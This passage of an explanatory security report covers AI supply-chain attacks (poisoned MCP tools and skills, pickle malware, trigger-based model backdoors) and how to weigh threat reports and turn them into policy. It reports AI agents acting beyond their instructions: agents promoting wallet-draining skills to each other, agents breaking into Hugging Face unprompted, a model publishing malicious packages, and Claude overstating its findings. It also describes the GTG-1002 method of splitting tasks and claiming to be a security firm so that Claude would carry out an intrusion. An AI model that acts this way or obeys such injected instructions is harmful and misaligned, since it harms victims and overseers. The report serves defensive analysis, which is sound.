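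Straiker, which sells protection for AI agents, considers about 5% of the ClawHub skills it analysed either malicious or in a dangerous grey area. Its figure may be higher only because this category is broader. Straiker also describes a clearer case of theft, in which attackers published malicious skills on ClawHub that emptied users' cryptocurrency wallets. Agents promoted these skills to each other on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Warning staff about suspicious downloads would be of limited use in such a case if an agent can pick the skill without asking anyone.

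Skills are also harder to inspect than most software. The security company Noma compares them with tools on MCP servers in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Defenders can record what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back. A skill becomes part of the text the model reads, and its effect depends on the rest of the conversation. The instruction "include all relevant background" may be harmless in a skill for writing meeting notes but lead the agent to disclose private correspondence in a skill for answering customers.

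### MCP servers and tools that run elsewhere

Between July and October 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, examined 542,207 open-source components for its report *Plug and Pray*. It looked for suspicious npm packages, PyPI packages, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine published the main results.

Among the MCP servers that OX Security flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 44% told the agent to send data out. None of the flagged skills ran code when installed or loaded, so a scanner that checked only for code running at installation would have missed them all. These percentages apply only to flagged components, not to all MCP servers or skills.

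CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* explains that tool poisoning can work even if the agent never uses the poisoned tool, because the model reads the tool descriptions as soon as the agent connects to the server. An instruction hidden in a calendar tool's description could therefore affect how the agent handles email.

A company can review an MCP server that runs on its own machines much as it reviews other software, by reading the code, recording the file's hash and allowing only that exact file to run. But OX Security found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, where the customer cannot see which code is running.

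Suppose the invoice assistant uses an online tool to convert foreign currencies. The assistant sends the invoice amount to the publisher's server, which returns it in pounds. Even if the publisher has put the tool's source code on GitHub and the company's reviewer has read every line, the reviewer can't confirm that the server runs that code. The publisher, or someone who has broken into the server, could later change the program to keep a copy of everything it receives. The company would see no difference if the exchange rates remained correct.

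The company can still save a copy of the tool's description and block the tool if the description changes, which would expose a newly added instruction. It can also restrict the assistant to sending only the amount and the currency, not the whole invoice, so a malicious converter would receive very little information.

OX Security found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, which left no clean version for comparison. In what MITRE calls a "rug pull", an attacker publishes a harmless component and corrupts it later. OX Security's result suggests that most attackers do not publish a harmless version first. Most malware on PyPI also arrives in new packages. The attacks on LiteLLM did much more damage than a typical malicious new package because they corrupted software that people already relied on. OX Security may have missed some later changes, because the publisher of a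 hosted tool can alter it without announcing a new version.

Finding out who is responsible for a server can also be difficult. OX Security could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Island, another security company, found in separate data that 84% of MCP packages with a known number of maintainers listed only one. Among packages with an identifiable owner, 92% had no link to an organisation that GitHub had verified. Island calls this a weak measure, because verification confirms who controls a web domain, not whether the code is safe. LiteLLM's owner was well known, but that did not prevent either attack. An identifiable owner still gives customers someone to contact and can make it possible to warn them.

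MCP marketplaces do little to vet the servers they list, so a listing is poor evidence that a server is safe. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes thousands of servers contributed by the community and names six registries where people can find them. When OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces, nine accepted it without review and only GitHub's registry blocked it.

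The reports contain fewer detailed accounts of theft through MCP servers than through code packages. But MITRE records a case in which attackers used a poisoned server to steal private data, so such theft has happened outside tests. Thefts through hosted tools may also be harder to discover, because much of the evidence stays on the publisher's machine.

### Models and datasets

A model downloaded from a public website can be dangerous because its file contains malicious code or because someone has trained the model to misbehave. The two problems need different checks.

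A pickle file can run code because it contains steps for rebuilding a Python object, and one of those steps can be a command. The command runs as the file loads, before the model is used, so an attack can succeed even if the model does not work.

In early 2025, ReversingLabs found malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face. The attackers had packed the files in a compressed format that Picklescan, the scanner Hugging Face used, could not open. The hidden code was an ordinary reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker and lets the attacker control it. Hugging Face removed the models after ReversingLabs reported them.

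Acronis found malware on Hugging Face disguised as datasets and AI applications as well as models. Developers may be especially likely to trust a dataset because it should contain only training examples. Neither discovery shows how many developers opened the files.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its answers. Someone could train a model to handle invoices correctly unless a certain phrase appears, in which case it would recommend payment whatever the amount. The file would contain no malicious code, so a code scanner would find nothing wrong. Storing the weights in a format that cannot run commands would remove the danger of a pickle file but leave the trained behaviour intact.

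An attacker could also create such behaviour indirectly by adding examples to a public dataset. A developer who trained a model on that data would build in the fault without knowing it. Testing might not reveal the fault unless a tester happened to use the phrase that triggers it.

Researchers have produced models with hidden behaviour in experiments, but the malicious files that Acronis and ReversingLabs describe relied on ordinary malware. Attackers have reason to prefer malware because it can give them control of a computer as soon as someone opens the file. Hidden behaviour in a model helps them only if a company uses the model for something valuable and the model receives the phrase that triggers it. However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because victims would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary mistake.

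### What is old and what is specific to AI

Most of these attacks would have worked without AI. Cory Michal, security chief at AppOmni, told ITPro that the March attack on LiteLLM was a software supply-chain compromise, not an abuse of a model's behaviour. Stolen publishing tokens, automatic updates and misleading package names have caused trouble for years. Aqua and LiteLLM both knew they had exposed credentials, and in both cases the attacker benefited because some of those credentials still worked.

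Many of the remedies are familiar too. Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026) calls them "really boring things we need to do" and lists keeping a record of each program's components, securing the process that builds it, and signing the result. These would not have stopped every attack, since LiteLLM's malware was signed, but they help a company quickly find out what it has installed and where it came from.

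AI makes some thefts more attractive. One gateway can hold keys to several expensive services, and a thief can start using stolen keys within hours. Developers' machines now contain login files for AI coding tools, and the October malware looked for these as well as older kinds of password.

The greater technical change is that plain-language instructions in a skill, a tool description or a package's documentation can cause the same harm as malicious code. Companies have long scanned programs for dangerous commands, but they have much less experience checking text for harmful instructions, especially when the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another.

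AI agents have also started to publish packages themselves. Researchers say OpenAI's agents made more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, in May 2026. RubyGems removed more than 500 of the packages as malicious, but OpenAI says the agents were carrying out benign tasks. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models published malicious packages on PyPI during a security test in which it was mistakenly left connected to the internet.

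## How far can the findings be trusted?

RubyGems and OpenAI disagree about whether the packages that OpenAI's agents uploaded were malicious. Both could be right, because a registry judges what a package's code can do and OpenAI was describing its agents' aims. Readers of threat reports often face this problem. Because one report can contain claims of very different quality, they can usually learn more by asking what the publisher recorded, and how it got from that record to each claim, than by deciding whether they trust the publisher.

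### Which cases did the publisher choose?

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic states that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations it describes. This doesn't measure how attackers generally use Claude, because Anthropic picked the cases for being notable and novel, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". An AI agent that breaks into a network is more novel than a user who asks for help with a script, so such agents would probably make up most of the selection whatever most attackers were doing.

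Publishing only the most novel cases can greatly exaggerate how often AI runs attacks. In a hypothetical example, a developer bans 1,000 accounts in a year, 950 for seeking help writing malware and 50 for letting the model run an attack. The developer publishes the twelve most novel cases, and ten of them come from the group of 50. AI therefore ran the attack in 83% of the published cases but in only 5% of the banned accounts.

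Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is much broader, but it too covers only some of the year's bans. An account banned after two suspicious requests would have left too little detail to be included, so the study may overrepresent busy attackers.

Selected cases are still good evidence that something can happen. Anthropic says that the autonomous method it documented in November 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One case in each class would be enough to make that true, so the claim is compatible with *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), in which the threat intelligence company Recorded Future concludes that most AI-enabled activity in the first half of the year still supported existing methods and did not replace them with fully autonomous attacks.

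### A percentage of what?

OX Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of flagged MCP servers, but a developer can't work out from that figure how risky it is to install an MCP server. Both of the invented registries in this table would produce the same 22%.

| | Registry A | Registry B |
|---|---|---|
| All servers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged servers | 50 | 2,000 |
| Flagged servers with hidden instructions | 11 | 440 |
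| Share of flagged servers | 22% | 22% |
| Share of all servers | 0.11% | 4.4% |

A developer who picked a server at random would be forty times as likely to get one with hidden instructions from Registry B.

Reports on break-ins have a similar problem when investigators cannot work out how the attacker got in. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that phishing began over a third of its cases in the first quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026). That share covers only the cases in which Talos could determine the point of entry. If a team handled 90 cases, explained 60 of them and traced 21 to phishing, those 21 would be 35% of the explained cases but 23% of all cases. The unexplained cases may also differ from the explained ones, because a phishing email often stays in the victim's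 mailbox, while an attacker who breaks into a server may delete its logs.

Two percentages can also match by accident. Elastic traced 44% of its confirmed cases of password-stealing malware to ClickFix, a fake prompt that tricks people into running a malicious command. *How AI is reshaping the threat landscape* (2026), from the security monitoring company Expel, attributes 43.7% of malware delivery to ClickFix-based techniques. Expel counted all kinds of malware delivery in the first quarter, while Elastic counted only password-stealing malware from April to September. Together the figures support the claim that ClickFix is common, but not that its true share is 44%.

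### What 27 cases can show

According to DQ Channels, Elastic's 44% comes from 12 of 27 cases. With so few cases, chance alone could have moved the percentage a long way, and a 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how far. If researchers drew many random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

The Wilson method suits small samples. Here *p* is the observed share (12 ÷ 27 = 0.4444), *n* is the number of cases (27), and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence.

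- **Centre:** (p + z²/(2n)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.4444 + 0.0711) ÷ 1.1423 ≈ 0.451
- **Distance to each end:** z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.1023 ÷ 1.1423 ≈ 0.176
- **Interval:** 0.451 ± 0.176, or roughly 28% to 63%

ClickFix might therefore account for anywhere from just over a quarter to well over half of such infections. With ten times as many cases and the same share (120 out of 270), the interval would narrow to about 39% to 50%.

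The calculation assumes that Elastic's cases are a random sample, but they come from the places where Elastic could investigate, and several might belong to one campaign. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the interval. A company can still conclude that ClickFix deserves attention, because even 28% would make it a major route. But the company cannot use the figure to show that ClickFix is more common than a method with a 35% share.

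Averages from small samples need the same care. In these 27 cases, attackers logged in with stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after infection. The average would also be eight if 26 attackers had taken four minutes and one had taken 112. A team that took seven minutes to respond would then be too late in 26 of the 27 cases. The median, the middle value when the cases are in order, would be more useful for planning.

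### When the categories change

Phishing rose from 7% to 23% of incidents between 2025 and 2026 in Microsoft's yearly report, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The magazine suggests that convincing AI-written messages are part of the reason. Over the same period, social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker, fell from 15% to 7%. That is odd, because phishing is normally a form of social engineering.

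| How the attacker got in | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 7% | 23% |
| Social engineering | 15% | 7% |
| Both together | 22% | 30% |

The magazine describes the second category as social engineering "overall", but that category is smaller than phishing, so it cannot include it. Microsoft must have counted the two separately, and the result depends on how its analysts distinguished them. Suppose an employee follows an email to a ClickFix page and runs the command it gives. One analyst could record this as phishing because it began with an email, and another as social engineering because the employee ran the command. In the summary of its 2026 report, Microsoft lists phishing, impersonation, ClickFix-style social engineering and "user execution" side by side, and a single attack could fit several of these.

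Adding the two categories together removes some of this uncertainty and gives a rise of eight percentage points, compared with sixteen for phishing alone. Even eight may be too high, because Microsoft reported in its 2025 edition that its incident response team traced 28% of breaches to "phishing or social engineering". If 28% is the right starting point, the combined share has hardly changed. The 22% and the 28% probably come from different sets of incidents, so comparing figures across the two editions is unreliable without checking Microsoft's definitions.

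One type of attack can also gain share because another has become less common. Help Net Security reports that a wave of attacks on Microsoft SharePoint servers pushed exploits of public-facing applications to a peak of 62% of Talos's cases in 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, that share had dropped to 18%, and phishing was again the most common. Phishing could have regained the lead even if the number of phishing attacks did not rise. If a team sees 60 software exploits, 20 phishing attacks and 20 other attacks in one quarter, phishing has a 20% share. If the number of exploits falls to ten the next quarter and nothing else changes, phishing's share doubles to 40%.

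None of these figures measures the use of AI. To show that AI caused a rise in phishing, Microsoft would need to know which messages attackers wrote with AI and how many people would have fallen for messages written without it.

### What surveys measure

In a survey by Darktrace, 92% of respondents were concerned about the effect of employees' AI agents on security. Respondents can be concerned, arguably with good reason, even if their companies have never had an incident with an agent. The figure would be more informative next to a comparison, such as the share concerned about email or suppliers. If 92% were concerned about those too, the figure would mainly reflect security staff's general concern about risks.

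The exact wording of a question also matters. Darktrace's 87% for the growing number of threats appears again further down its results page as the share who agree that AI is significantly increasing the sophistication and success rate of malware. These are different claims, because a team could face more threats without the malware improving. Darktrace may have asked two questions and received the same result, or summarised one question in two ways. It is safer to check the original question in the full report before quoting the figure.

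One of the main results of HiddenLayer's survey is the share of respondents who say that most or all of the AI models their organisations run internally are critical to business success. This figure measures respondents' opinions of the models' importance, and security staff may not know which models bring in revenue. "Critical" could also mean anything from "customers would notice an outage" to "the company would fail". A firm with two models also counts as much as a firm with two hundred.

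The main weakness of HiddenLayer's survey is that it records opinions rather than counting attacks or losses. A larger sample would only measure those opinions more precisely, and the survey already covers more than 500 people. In a random sample of that size, chance would usually shift a percentage by no more than about four points. HiddenLayer uses the survey to argue for monitoring AI systems while they run, a service it sells. The advice may be good, but Elastic's two cases of attackers working through AI applications are better evidence for it.

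### Google's evidence that AI helped find a flaw

The Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence in May 2026 that criminals had used AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's developer has had no time to fix. The criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google told the developer about the flaw and may have stopped the attack.

Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the attack script and the kind of flaw it exploited. They had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model to examine, because Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini.

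The script had detailed help menus, and its explanatory comments read like those in a programming course. Criminals have little reason to write such comments in attack tools, but language models routinely add them. The invented severity score followed CVSS, the standard rating system. Nobody could have published an official score, because the developer did not yet know about the flaw. A person might have made one up, but models are well known for supplying plausible false details.

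The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second step of a login, because the developer had coded an exception that contradicted the rule requiring that step. Traditional testing tools look for crashes and for data that reaches dangerous parts of a program, and this code did not crash. According to Google, language models are increasingly good at spotting such contradictions because they can infer what a developer meant the code to do.

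The comments and the score are good evidence that a model helped write the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. In a hypothetical set of 100 new flaws, criminals found ten with AI and 90 by hand. They had a model write the script for all ten of the flaws found with AI and for 45 of those found by hand. Investigators would then see 55 scripts that looked AI-written, but AI would have found the flaw in only ten (18%) of those cases.

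The flaw is a contradiction in the code, which makes it more likely that AI found it, but human researchers also find such contradictions by reading code. Google did not name the product, so outsiders can't easily judge how hard the flaw was to find. "High confidence" is the analysts' judgement, not a measured error rate. The safest reading is that AI very probably helped to build the attack and may well have helped to find the flaw.

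### GTG-1002 and its critics

Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage group GTG-1002 is probably the most disputed publication in this field. After detecting the group, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

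The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, which worked as follows:

1. An operator entered a target. The framework split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and the operators told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems with ordinary scanning tools, often working on several targets at once.
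3. It looked for a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and tested the code. An operator reviewed the results and approved the attack.
4. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems. Operators approved access to the most sensitive ones.
5. It searched databases and sorted what it found by its value as intelligence. An operator decided what to steal.
6. Claude kept written records throughout, so another operator could take over.

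Anthropic's best-known claim is that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its analysts based this on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude was receiving several requests a second, faster than anyone could type them. Anthropic first published the speed as "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

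The speed shows that software was sending the requests automatically, but not how good Claude's decisions were, since an ordinary scanning program can work just as fast. The 80 to 90% figure also depends on what is counted. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between about 1% and 14%. The human share of the approvals was 100%, because people made all of them, perhaps four to six in each campaign. The figure also covers only the attacks themselves. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it.

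Claude was also unreliable. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic disclosed these failures itself, although they make its model look worse and its story less dramatic, which is a reason to believe they happened.

Critics objected most strongly to what Anthropic left out of its report, which contained no indicators of compromise. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an academic's commentary on the case, calls these the main omission, because investigators usually publish them after a break-in. British security researcher Kevin Beaumont told his followers that the report held nothing defenders could act on and that existing products could already detect the tools involved. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt",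 according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. She also asked for sample prompts, code and failures. These would have been more useful than a list of network addresses for testing the claim about autonomy, because an address can show that a break-in happened but not whether a person or the AI chose each step.

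Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and other partners, but had chosen not to release them publicly. He also described the operation more cautiously than the report had, as "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people.

Private sharing may well have helped the partners, and it let some outsiders check part of Anthropic's report, but it did nothing for other companies. Attackers can abandon addresses once they see them on a public list, but secrecy probably protected less here than it would have during the attack, because Anthropic had already banned the accounts and told some of the victims.

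The link to China is also hard to verify. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped during a Chinese holiday. Working hours alone are weak evidence, because many people share a time zone and an attacker can imitate a schedule. Klein said he could not reveal everything Anthropic knew. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the group might have wanted to be caught to send Washington a message. Nobody has published evidence for that theory.

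Later publications have repeated Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign more often than they have confirmed it. MITRE's ATT&CK entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites that account for the group's techniques. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says that GTG-1002 "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", but it also relies on Anthropic. Repetition can also introduce errors. CyberScoop's article opens by saying that at least 30 organisations were breached, although Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and only a handful of successes.

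Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators for several groups. Microsoft's evidence from victims also supports Anthropic's account of the Russian group GTG-20006. This makes Anthropic's investigations more credible in general, but it adds no evidence about what happened inside GTG-1002's victim organizations.

The broader claim that AI agents can carry out most steps of a real break-in is much better supported now than it was in November 2025. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted then that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them to, and outside investigators examined the records. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft's 2026 report also describes JadePuffer, a campaign identified the same month, as a sign that attackers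 are moving to fully autonomous attacks. Readers can still regard the figure of 80 to 90% for GTG-1002 as one company's estimate.

### Publishers with something to sell

Card's complaint about marketing applies to much of this literature. Anthropic ends its report on GTG-1002 by urging security teams to try AI for defence, and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively. Google, Microsoft and Darktrace also sell products to counter the threats they describe. A publisher can slant a report without inventing anything, by choosing the most alarming cases, picking the larger of two percentages or recommending a new product where a changed setting would do.

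Vendors reply that nobody else has the data. Microsoft calls its position a "unique vantage point", which is fair because no university can see the logins and emails of millions of organisations. Only Anthropic could read what GTG-1002 asked Claude to do. If readers ignored every publisher with a commercial interest, they would lose most of the direct evidence about AI misuse.

Reports that carry a university's name can have the same problem. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. The working paper carried the name of MIT's Sloan School of Management, but two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk.

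The paper's tables show how it reached the figure. It recorded 2,811 attacks and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups it considered "AI-enabled". That number is exactly the sum of all the attacks it lists for eight groups, from LockBit with 815 to Funksec with 74. If a group had used AI for anything, all of its attacks counted, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks used AI.

The result also depended heavily on how each group was labelled. Without LockBit, the share would have fallen from 81% to 52%. The paper cites CISA advisories for LockBit and several other groups, but *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that none of those advisories mentions AI. For Akira, the third-largest group, the source is an article whose title predicts AI-driven attacks by Akira in 2025, after the period the paper covers.

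Even so, others repeated the claim in stronger terms. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that more than 2,272 attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and described the figure as "based on comprehensive, real-world data". In comments quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont, an incident responder, objected that serious investigators still traced most incidents to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in late 2025, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that the school said a revised version was on the way.

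Safe Security's involvement was a good reason to examine the figure closely, but the counting method made it worthless. A vendor's figure can still be sound if its method is. Readers should be most careful with the step from a finding to a recommendation, where a commercial interest can have the most influence. They can also check whether a second publisher, with different records and ideally a different product, reports the same finding. Elastic and Expel, for example, have separate customers, but both benefit if readers worry about malware.

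Developers can help by letting outsiders investigate and reach their own conclusions, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack.

### A scale for grading evidence

A security team can put a letter grade beside each claim it plans to use, to show how far it trusts that claim. The grade applies to the claim rather than the whole report, because claims in the same report may deserve different grades.

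| Grade | Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least two organisations with separate records support the claim | GTG-20006 attacked hotel guests; ClickFix is a common way to deliver malware |
| B | One organisation saw the activity directly and published details that others can check | Suspected ShinyHunters members used Claude in break-ins, for which Anthropic published attackers' addresses |
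| C | One organisation reports or infers something that outsiders cannot check | AI did 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work; AI found the flaw that Google reported |
| D | The evidence measures something other than the claim | Darktrace's 92%, quoted as a rate of incidents; the MIT paper's 80% |

The scale grades how well the evidence supports a claim, not how serious the threat is. Claims about how common something is need an extra check, because even an A for a particular attack doesn't show how often it happens. The team should write percentages as counts out of a total, such as "12 of Elastic's 27 cases" instead of "44%".

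Grades can change. If one of GTG-1002's victims published logs that matched Anthropic's account, the grade for the break-in at that organisation would move to A. The estimate of 80 to 90% would stay at C until Anthropic let someone else examine and count the requests.

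## How does a finding become security policy?

Before a finding can become policy, someone has to compare it with the company's own systems and decisions, because even a well-supported claim may not require the company to do anything. The hotel Wi-Fi attacks are well documented, for example, but a firm whose staff never travel needs no rule about them.

Security leaders seem to find it hard to turn findings into policy. For *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 401 professionals, including 67 chief information security officers. Of those officers, 91% said they valued threat intelligence, but only 26% said it drove their decisions. That 26% is about 17 people, so sampling error could put the true share anywhere from 17% to 38%, still far below 91%.

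### Writing the questions first

Analysts call the questions they must answer "intelligence requirements". A useful requirement is tied to a decision, the person who makes it and a deadline. "What are the latest AI threats?" is a poor requirement because analysts could answer it with almost any report without helping anyone decide what to do.

Calder Insurance is an invented company with 800 employees. Its AI assistant reads customers' claims, and its programmers use LiteLLM gateways to reach several model providers. In January 2026, its security chief writes down three questions:

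| Question | Decision it supports | Who decides | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone compromised software that can read our model keys? | Whether to shut the software down and replace the keys | Security chief | Within a day |
| Are attackers hiding instructions in documents that customers send? | What the claims assistant may do without a person | Head of claims | Every quarter |
| Which flaws in our remote-access equipment are attackers exploiting? | What to patch first | Head of IT | Every working day |

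Departments often need different information about the same attackers. For *A different cup of TI*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence. One, who led a bank's intelligence team, said the staff who monitor the network wanted indicators and attack methods, while the risk department wanted to know whether criminals had the ability and intent to disrupt the bank. Only six of the 14 had defined criteria or intelligence requirements for judging their sources.

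Calder's first and third questions resemble what security chiefs told the SANS Institute they wanted. For the coming year, 79% prioritized information about flaws that attackers are actively targeting, and 77% prioritized the methods of specific attackers. Business-focused reports came last among report types, at 41%. SANS attributes this to a shortage of such reports rather than a lack of demand, but chiefs may also find them less useful.

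### Four tests for each finding

Calder's analyst puts each new finding through four tests, starting with the quickest:

1. Do we run this component?
2. Is the attack path open here?
3. Have attackers used this method outside a laboratory?
4. What decision would change?

The table shows the results for five findings from 2026.

| Finding | Do we run it? | Is the path open? | Seen in attacks? | What changes? |
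|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM releases | Yes | Yes, if a gateway installs new releases automatically | Yes | Check every gateway, replace exposed keys |
| Malicious OpenClaw skills | No, staff may not install OpenClaw | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Malware sent over hotel Wi-Fi | Yes, staff travel with laptops | No, laptops connect through company phones | Yes | Nothing |
| False instructions saved in an assistant's memory | Yes | Yes, the claims assistant reads customers' emails | Mainly in tests | Switch off the assistant's memory |
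| A self-spreading worm run by AI | Unclear | Unclear | No, only in research | Nothing yet, look again in six months |

MITRE's maturity ratings help with the third test, but a finding can still justify action when the answer is "no". Attacks on an assistant's memory have worked mainly in tests, but the claims assistant doesn't need to remember anything between claims, so Calder can remove the risk and lose almost nothing. If the memory were essential, the chief might reasonably wait for stronger evidence.

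A company with poor records often has to answer the first test with "we don't know", and the analyst should write that down instead of guessing "no". Finding the answer then becomes an urgent task with its own deadline.

### From the LiteLLM attack to three rules

On 24 March 2026, Calder's analyst reads that malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI are stealing passwords and keys. The company's records show two gateways, and neither has installed a malicious version. But the records may be incomplete, so the team searches its network logs for other machines that connect to a model provider. After two days it finds a third gateway, which a group of data scientists set up the previous autumn. That gateway always fetched the newest release and had installed a malicious version, 1.82.8.

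The team disconnects the machine before replacing any keys, because the malware's backdoor could otherwise steal the new ones. Calder's eleven AI applications share one key for each provider, so when the team cancels those keys, every application stops working for an afternoon.

The chief drafts a rule for each of the three problems that the incident exposed:

1. The security team keeps a list of every AI gateway, with its owner, its version, the keys it holds and the data it can reach. A gateway that isn't on the list may not connect to a model provider.
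2. Build systems install only approved package versions, which they identify by file hash. New releases wait three days, unless the security team approves an urgent fix sooner.
3. Each application has its own key for each provider, with a spending limit. Keys expire after an hour where the provider allows it, and after 30 days elsewhere.

The second rule specifies a file hash because an attacker can point an existing version label at malicious code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy. The hash changes if anyone alters the file. The approved list also has to include packages that other packages install, since LiteLLM may be one of them.

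Expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a key. On average, a 30-day key stolen at a random moment will work for another 15 days, and a one-hour key for another 30 minutes. But expiry doesn't help much while malware is still running on the gateway, because the malware can steal each new key as it arrives.

The analyst then maps each rule to an attack technique in MITRE's ATLAS and to an outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An outcome is a result a security programme should achieve.

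| Rule | Technique | NIST outcome | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway list | AML.T0010.001, AI Software | ID.AM-02, software inventories | Security team | How long does it take to find every copy of a named package? |
| Approved versions | AML.T0010.001, AI Software | ID.RA-07, managing changes | Head of engineering | Does a build fail if an engineer tries to install an unlisted file? |
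| Separate, short-lived keys | AML.T0012, Valid Accounts | PR.AA, identity and access control | Head of IT | Can the team replace one key without stopping other applications? |

The mapping saves work when a later report describes a different poisoned package under AML.T0010.001, because the analyst can check whether existing rules cover it before anyone writes a new one. Many teams already work this way with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (2025), 86% of respondents said they used it.

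Each check tests whether a rule works, not whether staff have read it. The chief sets the first review for the end of October 2026.

### What NIST, OWASP and Google add

ATLAS describes what attackers do. Three other frameworks help a company decide how to respond, each at a different point.

NIST's framework for AI is the broadest. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) take the outcomes of the general Cybersecurity Framework and add advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. For AI used in defence, for example, they suggest under ID.AM-02 that inventories include models, keys, agents, and their integrations and permissions. This advice also suits any gateway. They also recommend AI research papers as a source of threat intelligence, since new jailbreaks and prompt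 injection techniques are more likely to appear there than in ordinary security reports.

The profile is still the preliminary draft from December 2025. In November 2026, NIST was reviewing comments on it, and its project page had been retitled *Cyber SI Profile*. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

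The draft profile gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3, but a company shouldn't build its budget around those numbers. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), NIST says it prefers to drop them because priorities differ between industries and may soon be out of date. It also warns that a low number could make it harder for a security team to justify work that is critical to its company. The profile is voluntary, but a law firm's article on Mondaq, *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark for diligence.

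OWASP's list is narrower and more useful for the second test, whether an attack path is open. OWASP (2025) developed its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* with more than 100 experts and released it in December 2025. It covers agents that plan, act and make decisions, so Calder's head of claims could check which of the ten risks apply to the claims assistant. The list is less suited to a gateway, which mainly passes requests along. For supply-chain problems, Megas and colleagues refer to LLM03, Supply Chain, in OWASP's separate list for language-model applications.

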